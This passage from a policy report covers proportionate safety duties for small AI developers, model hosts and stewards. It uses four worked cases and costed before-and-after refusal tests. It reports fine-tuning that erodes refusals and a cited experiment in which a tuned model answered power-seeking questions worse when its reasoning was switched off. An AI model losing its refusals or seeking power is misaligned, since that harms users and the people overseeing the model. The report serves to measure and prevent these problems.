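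The reporting duties depend on what the steward does. Under a March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a foundation that only manages a project's branding or donations doesn't have to report. One that runs the project's servers has to report severe security incidents. One that also supplies engineers has to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. This is a good way to keep duties proportionate, because no organisation has to report something it has no means of knowing.

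The same draft includes an example very close to Case A. An individual publishes a free software library on a public repository and accepts donations, and a manufacturer builds the library into its product. Neither the individual nor the repository has any duties. The manufacturer has to check the library, which can involve looking up known vulnerabilities, reviewing its update history or running extra security tests.

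A similar rule for AI could require the university in Case C, or a non-profit that maintains an open base model, to publish a safety policy and a contact address, and to warn users about serious problems it discovers. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, notes many open questions about a steward's responsibilities, so it is too early to know how well the role works even for ordinary software.

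It would work less well for models. A software project can usually repair a vulnerability and send out an update. But if an upstream developer corrects its base model, existing adapters may need retraining because their makers fitted them to the old weights. Some dangers also aren't faults that anyone can repair. For example, a genome model that can design a harmful virus may be working as intended.

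The rule in the draft's example also works only when a company between the developer and the public can check the model. The cooking app has such a company, but someone who downloads the recipe adapter and chats with it at home does not.

### What a host could reasonably do

Current EU product law places few obligations on hosts. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, storing software on an open repository doesn't by itself make the host its supplier. Under the liability directive, an online platform can be liable if it lets consumers buy from traders, meets certain further conditions and fails to identify a responsible business within a month of a victim's request. A platform that offers a hobbyist's model as a free download will rarely meet these conditions.

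Making hosts liable for every file would be a mistake. They can't investigate millions of models, so they would probably delete anything doubtful and demand proof of identity from everyone else. Unknown developers would suffer most, and people who want harmful models could move to a less careful site.

A narrower duty would rely on the host's existing ability to contact uploaders. If a university found that a popular medical model recommended dangerous doses, for example, anyone could look up the model's declared derivatives, but the host could notify all their uploaders within minutes.

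The host could also test widely used models. On Hugging Face, about 44,000 models, or 1.5% of repositories, get nearly all the downloads. If a standard refusal test took one hour on an H100 chip at $1.80 an hour, testing all of them would cost about $80,000. Many of them aren't chat models and wouldn't need the test. If the host waits until a model is popular, some people will already have a copy, but the host won't have to test hundreds of thousands of adapters that nobody uses.

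### The four cases under each option

The table shows what each kind of rule could achieve in the four cases. In the liability column, "directive" means the EU's revised liability rules.

| Case | Duty on the fine-tuner | Duty on the upstream developer | Liability | Duty on the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recipe adapter | The hobbyist tests refusals before and after | Publishes the effects of typical fine-tuning | A company that sells an app pays for injuries; the hobbyist doesn't | Tests the adapter if it becomes popular |
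| B: hiring model | The firm tests its rankings for bias | Supplies documentation, but can't test the rankings | Discrimination alone gives no claim under the directive | Little, since the firm sells directly to employers |
| C: genome model | Anyone who trains it further declares the new data | The lab declares its data and tests the model before release | Likely to come too late | Operates the access checks that the lab chooses |
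| D: likeness adapter | The uploader obtains consent, if anyone can identify them | Can clean the training data, but can't stop the adapter | The victim has to find the uploader | Removes the adapter |

For the recipe adapter, the upstream developer can do the resource-intensive work once, and the host can check the few adapters that warrant it. The hobbyist's test is still useful because no other test covers this adapter on the day of release. For an adapter with a handful of users, the risk is low enough that guidance may be sufficient.

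The hiring firm can't pass its main duty to anyone else. The company that trained the base model doesn't know how the firm turned past hiring decisions into rankings, or which applicants employers will rank. A rule that relied mainly on upstream developers would leave the applicants in Case B with almost no protection from a biased ranking.

The lab in Case C trained its own model, so it is the upstream developer, even though it has only four researchers. Rules that assume upstream developers are large would either give it duties it can't meet or, if they set a high threshold, exempt it entirely. Its duties have to apply before release, because it loses control of the model afterwards. The duty to declare new data then passes to anyone who trains the model further.

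In Case D, the uploader should in principle have a duty, but it is hard to enforce against an anonymous account. The developer of the image model doesn't know the adapter exists. The host doesn't know whether the woman agreed to it, but it can ask the uploader for proof and take the file down if none arrives.

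## Tests and records a small developer can afford

Two kinds of test are realistic for small developers. Screening with cheap benchmarks shows whether a model is capable enough to need serious study. A before-and-after test shows what fine-tuning changed by asking the base model and the fine-tuned model the same questions.

### Screening a model behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in-the-blanks policy for companies that train their own models but are well behind the leaders. Before release, the company checks three conditions:

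1. The model scores below a set line on every benchmark of general ability, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), MATH and HumanEval (short programming tasks).
2. It also scores below every line on cheap tests of hazardous ability, which cover laboratory protocols, finding security holes and programming.
3. The company did not specially train it on chemical or biological data, such as DNA sequences.

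If all three hold, the company treats the model as safe to release where catastrophes are concerned. Otherwise, it starts a much more demanding programme, in which testers try as hard as a well-equipped criminal would to get dangerous help from the model, including by fine-tuning it on harmful tasks. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the results, and the company stops development if it can neither rule out a dangerous ability nor protect against it.

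METR leaves the thresholds blank and prints reference scores beside them, all from models released in 2024. These scores are now badly out of date. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year, and at that rate, matching a mid-2024 model now takes about a ninetieth of the compute it took then. Many ordinary small models today would probably exceed a general capability threshold set just under GPT-4o's 76.6% on MATH. On MMLU, OpenAI's o1 already scored 91.8%, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

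The general lines exist to show that a model is behind the frontier, so they should move as the frontier moves. A company could use harder benchmarks and look up the leading models' scores each year at Artificial Analysis, the independent tester that METR cites. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* would be a poor substitute because it covers models only through October 2025.

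The hazard lines shouldn't rise just because the best models have improved. Leading companies can run their models behind filters, but an open model with the same ability would have none. Human experts are a steadier reference. In METR's figures, they score 79% on ProtocolQA and 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, two tests about laboratory work. The programming line needs new questions because its reference score comes from problems published in spring 2024, which newer models may have seen in training.

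The template is designed for a company with a chief executive, a committee and an auditor, so it doesn't suit the hobbyist in Case A. But a fine-tuner can mostly rely on the upstream developer's scores, if that developer ran the tests without refusals. The genome model in Case C rightly fails the data condition at once. However, the heavier tests are mostly about chatbots that help people, and METR notes that biological design tools may need more than the template covers.

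### The before-and-after test

For a fine-tuned chat model, the procedure is short:

1. Choose the questions, the settings and the measure before seeing any results.
2. Put the same questions to both models, with the same instructions and settings.
3. Have the same judge, usually another AI model, label every answer as a refusal or as compliance, and read a sample by hand.
4. Report both rates, the difference and its margin of error.

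Suppose the hobbyist uses 300 harmful requests. The base model complies with 6 of them (2%) and the recipe model with 27 (9%). If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the rise and its 95% interval are

$$7 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{300} + \frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{300}} = 7 \pm 3.6 \text{ points},$$

or roughly 3 to 11 points. The samples aren't really independent, since both models got the same questions and some requests are easier to refuse than others. It is better to count how often the two models differed on the same request:

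| | Recipe model refuses | Recipe model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Base model refuses | 272 | 22 |
| Base model complies | 1 | 5 |

These counts are also invented, but they match the totals above. Only the 23 requests on which the models differ are evidence about the change, and the paired interval is a little narrower, about 4 to 10 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals like these are unreliable below a few hundred questions. The hobbyist can check the result by treating each disagreement as a coin flip. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 1, in either direction, would happen about once in 175,000 tries.

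By the 3/n rule from the cyberattack example, a recipe model that refused all 300 requests could still give harmful answers to about 1% of such requests, or 100 in every 10,000.

Small tests can miss sizable changes in a model's behavior. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters on medical advice and measured how small a change his tests could reliably find. (He is a Stanford lecturer, not the Anthropic scientist quoted earlier.) With 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points. With 300 requests and the rates in the example, it is about 5 points. Halving that figure takes four times as many requests.

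Reworded requests are no substitute for new ones. Kaplan found that asking each question in six ways could triple the variance of a comparison, because a model tends to treat all six alike. With variance tripled, 300 reworded requests would provide only about as much information as 100 separate ones.

### Settings that change the answer

Many small models can now reason at length before they answer, and users can switch this off to save time. In one of Kaplan's experiments, training on correct medical advice lowered a model's refusal rate by 9 points with reasoning on, which was within the noise, and by 31 points with it off. Another version, trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful, was asked whether it would seek more power or resources than it needed. It looked normal with reasoning on but was 30 points worse with it off. Anyone who tests a reasoning model should therefore test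 it with reasoning on and off.

The developer also has to test the exact file that goes online. Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model several times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, one version complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. A hobbyist who retrains the adapter to fix a typo in the recipes has a new model, and the old test result doesn't apply to it.

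The result of a safety test can also depend on which requests it uses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on school maths was safer than its base model on one public set of requests and less safe on another. A regulator or host would have to name a standard set so that developers couldn't pick the one that makes their model look safest.

An AI judge's mistakes mostly cancel when it labels both models' answers. In Kaplan's tests, the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, so a small developer gains more from extra questions than from an expensive judge. The mistakes stop canceling if fine-tuning changes the form of the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the harmful requests as multiple-choice questions when a model has learned to reply with a single letter.

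IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, suggests a pass mark under which an application should be at least as safe as its base model. Applied literally, this would fail about half of all models whose safety hadn't changed, because chance alone would make them score slightly worse. Under a workable version, the developer would have to explain or repair a drop only if every value in the interval indicates a drop in safety.

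Comparing a model only with its base can also make it look safer than it is if the base was bad. In the maths experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.1% to 6.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and fell from 27.0% to 8.5% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen. The Llama's final rate was still the lower of the two, so a card should give the rates for both the base and the finished model as well as the difference.

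### Free tools, time and cost

The software is free and up to date. Inspect Evals, AISI's library of ready-made tests, had a new release on 23 November 2026, according to the package page for *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). One of its tests, described in AISI's *StrongREJECT*, gives a refusal zero and scores other answers up to 5 for how specific and convincing they are. This helps identify answers that comply in form but are too vague to be useful.

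Moonshot, an open-source toolkit from Singapore, includes AILuminate, a general set of harmful requests. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains that a tester picks a test and the number of questions, and gets a grade from A to E. The grade is too coarse for a before-and-after comparison, but the tester can also download detailed results.

Developers can also use public question sets directly. SORRY-Bench has 440 harmful requests in 44 categories and includes a judge model for scoring responses. XSTest adds 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, which could reveal unnecessary refusals, such as a recipe model that won't explain how to kill a lobster. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a program that calculates a paired difference and its uncertainty interval from a table of results. AISI's optstop ends a test once the estimate is precise enough.

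None of these comes with a price for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the cost is easy to estimate. Two models answering 300 requests at about 400 tokens each produce 240,000 tokens. A rented H100 can generate these in four minutes at 1,000 tokens a second, a cautious estimate for a GPU handling many requests at once. Judging the answers takes a few more minutes, and downloads and set-up take most of the first hour. Even at $5 an hour, well above the price used earlier, the total is about $5.

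The graphics card in Case A might generate 50 tokens a second and finish in 80 minutes, with electricity as the only cost. Reasoning makes answers much longer. At 3,000 tokens each, the same test takes half an hour on the H100 and ten hours on the graphics card. Published experiments suggest these estimates are reasonable, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained 80 models on a single rented A100, which is older and slower than the H100.

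Checking the model's answers by hand probably takes longer than running the test. A hobbyist should allow an evening for the first attempt and much less time for the next.

The record can fit on one page. It needs the exact versions of both models, the question set, the settings (including whether reasoning was on), the judge, the counts and the date. The developer should keep the full answers but not publish them, because some may contain working instructions for a crime.

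### What cheap tests miss

A cheap hazard test can understate what a model can do, because bringing out the model's full ability costs money. AISI found that success at hacking tasks rises by about the same amount each time testers double the number of tokens a model may use. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Any developer can afford one attempt, but the 150 attempts in the earlier example of a capability threshold would cost about $1,500.

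Public test questions also leak into training data. A model that has seen a biology test can look more dangerous than it is, and one that has learned to refuse 300 well-known requests can look safer than it is. Comparing two models removes some of this distortion, but a fine-tuned model might still refuse the well-known requests and answer new ones. The developer can check for this at little expense by writing fifty requests of its own and keeping them unpublished.

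Small developers cannot afford to test for rare failures. If a model fails on 0.01% of questions, it takes about 92,000 questions to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is the confidence level IMDA's guide mentions. The guide estimates that roughly 10,000 questions are enough for near certainty, but that many give only a 63% chance.

A general test also misses harms specific to a field. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) argues for testing the finished application against its own list of risks, since changing an instruction or adding document search can also weaken a model's safety. IMDA advises at least 30 to 50 test questions for a narrow topic. For the recipe model, these might cover allergies, home canning and undercooked chicken.

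The hiring firm in Case B needs different tests. IMDA recommends comparing outcomes across groups and also changing one personal detail at a time. For the second test, the firm could make two copies of each of 500 CVs, identical except that one has a man's first name and the other a woman's, and have the model score both. If the scores differ in 100 pairs and the man's copy scores higher in 65 of them, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a split that uneven less than once in 200 tries. Comparing real outcomes is meant to catch bias that changing names can miss, such as a model marking women down for career breaks.

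Finally, users combine adapters. Someone can load the recipe adapter together with another that makes the model chattier, which adds two corrections to the same weights:

$$W' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

Testing two adapters separately doesn't show how they behave together. A hundred adapters for one base model make 4,950 possible pairs, too many for any developer to test. The model card should therefore state that the developer tested the adapter alone, and name the base model used.

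### Proposals for tiered duties

Few people have proposed a full set of tiered duties that includes small developers. The EU's rules add duties for sensitive uses, while the American state laws add them based first on compute and then on revenue. Three other proposals use different triggers.

| Proposal | What brings heavier duties | Lightest level | Heaviest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | One score above a line, or special training on chemical or biological data | Cheap benchmarks and public scores | Full capability tests, outside review and secured weights |
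| IMDA | Higher stakes and more likely failures | A small, representative test | No known failures on the gravest harms, plus expert testers |
| Williams and colleagues | Altered safeguards or another warning sign, if the law covers the base model | No legal duty | Registration and proof that the risk is acceptable |

IMDA's approach suits Case B best because it takes into account the people a system affects, not only those who use it. IMDA also treats fine-tuning itself as a reason to expect more failures, and advises developers who can't afford a full benchmark to run part of one. But the approach is voluntary and covers finished applications, not model weights published on a website. METR's data condition is the only trigger in the table that would reliably apply to Case C.

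Williams and colleagues are the most careful about the burden on developers. They would accept evidence that the upstream developer's safety case still holds after a modification, so a small firm would not have to write its own. They also warn that there may be too few experts if too many developers need full safety cases. None of the three takes the number of downloads into account, although a harmless-looking adapter with a million users can do more damage than a more harmful one with ten.

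### An illustrative scale

The scale below combines these proposals with the evidence in earlier sections. Nobody has adopted it, and its numbers are only examples.

| Step | Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short card | Everyone who publishes a model | Base model, data, purpose, tests run (or "none") and a contact | At upload |
| Before-and-after test | Anyone who sells a fine-tuned model or a product built on one, and developers of free ones with over 10,000 downloads | 300 harmful requests where the model can answer them, plus a test for its own field | Before the sale, or within 60 days of passing the mark |
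| Expert review | Anyone who trains on listed hazardous data | A declaration, measurements of the relevant ability and two outside reviewers | Before releasing the weights |

A model card is meant to show the next person what they are building on, and to help anyone who finds a flaw in a model trace the models derived from it. Developers have to fill it in truthfully for this to work, so "none" has to be an acceptable answer under tests. A lighter requirement to name only the base model would be enough for tracing but would leave out the data and the test results.

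At 2,500 new models a day, spending ten minutes on each card would take developers about 85 working years every year, mostly for models that hardly anyone will download. This is a strong objection to requiring cards. But if the host's software fills in everything it already knows and the developer needs two minutes for the rest, the total falls to about 17 working years, which seems acceptable. The penalty for a missing card should also be mild. The host could leave the model out of its search results until the card is complete, which would make fines unnecessary.

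The test is meant to stop developers from unknowingly passing on a model that has lost its refusals or treats people unfairly. Inspecting the training data can't replace it, because the data doesn't predict the result. For a commercial product, an evening's work and a few dollars are trivial. The loss of safety can also be far larger than in the worked example. In *HyperSafe* (2026), the average share of harmful responses rose from 1–5% to 19–31%.

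Publishing the number may achieve little for free models. The developer of an "uncensored" model would advertise the number, and no one has shown that users read warnings on model cards. The test is still useful to a company deciding whether to build on the model, but the host could run it just as well. If a host is willing to do so, the second proportionality question is a reason not to require it of the hobbyist. A seller can't pass the duty to a host, because only the seller knows what the product is for.

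The review is meant to prevent a release that helps someone make a dangerous organism, so it has to happen before the weights go online. A declaration alone would be less work and should be enough when the listed data is absent. When the data is present, someone other than the developer has to judge what the model can do with it, because the developer has an interest in the answer.

If 30 groups a year needed a review and two experts spent three days on each, the reviews would take 180 expert days. That is a small effort for even a slight reduction in the risk of an epidemic. But experts have no agreed standard for deciding whether a genome model is too dangerous. Cautious reviewers could block useful vaccine research for months, and a four-person lab has little power to argue. A fixed list of questions, a 30-day limit and written reasons would help, but the list of hazardous data should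 stay short until researchers develop a standard.

### The four cases on the scale

| Case | Step | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| A: recipe adapter | Card | Two minutes at upload, and a test only if the adapter becomes popular or the hobbyist sells it |
| B: hiring model | Card and test | Tests for bias before the first sale, in addition to its duties under EU law |
| C: genome model | Card, and review if listed viruses are in the data | Names the organisms and measures how well the model predicts the listed ones |
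| D: likeness adapter | Card | Also needs the consent of the person depicted, under a separate rule |

A company that builds a cooking app on the recipe adapter has to run the test, even if the adapter has only twelve downloads. The hiring firm gets no relief for having only twelve employees, but its test costs little compared with the rest of its EU paperwork. The lab in Case C could avoid review by leaving the listed viruses out of its data, and it is reasonable for a rule to encourage that when the research doesn't need them. If the lab trained its model from scratch, it has no earlier model to compare with, so it reports the measurements without a comparison.

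Case D doesn't really belong on the scale, because the harm depends on consent, which a test wouldn't measure. The consent rule has to apply from the first upload, whatever the number of downloads.
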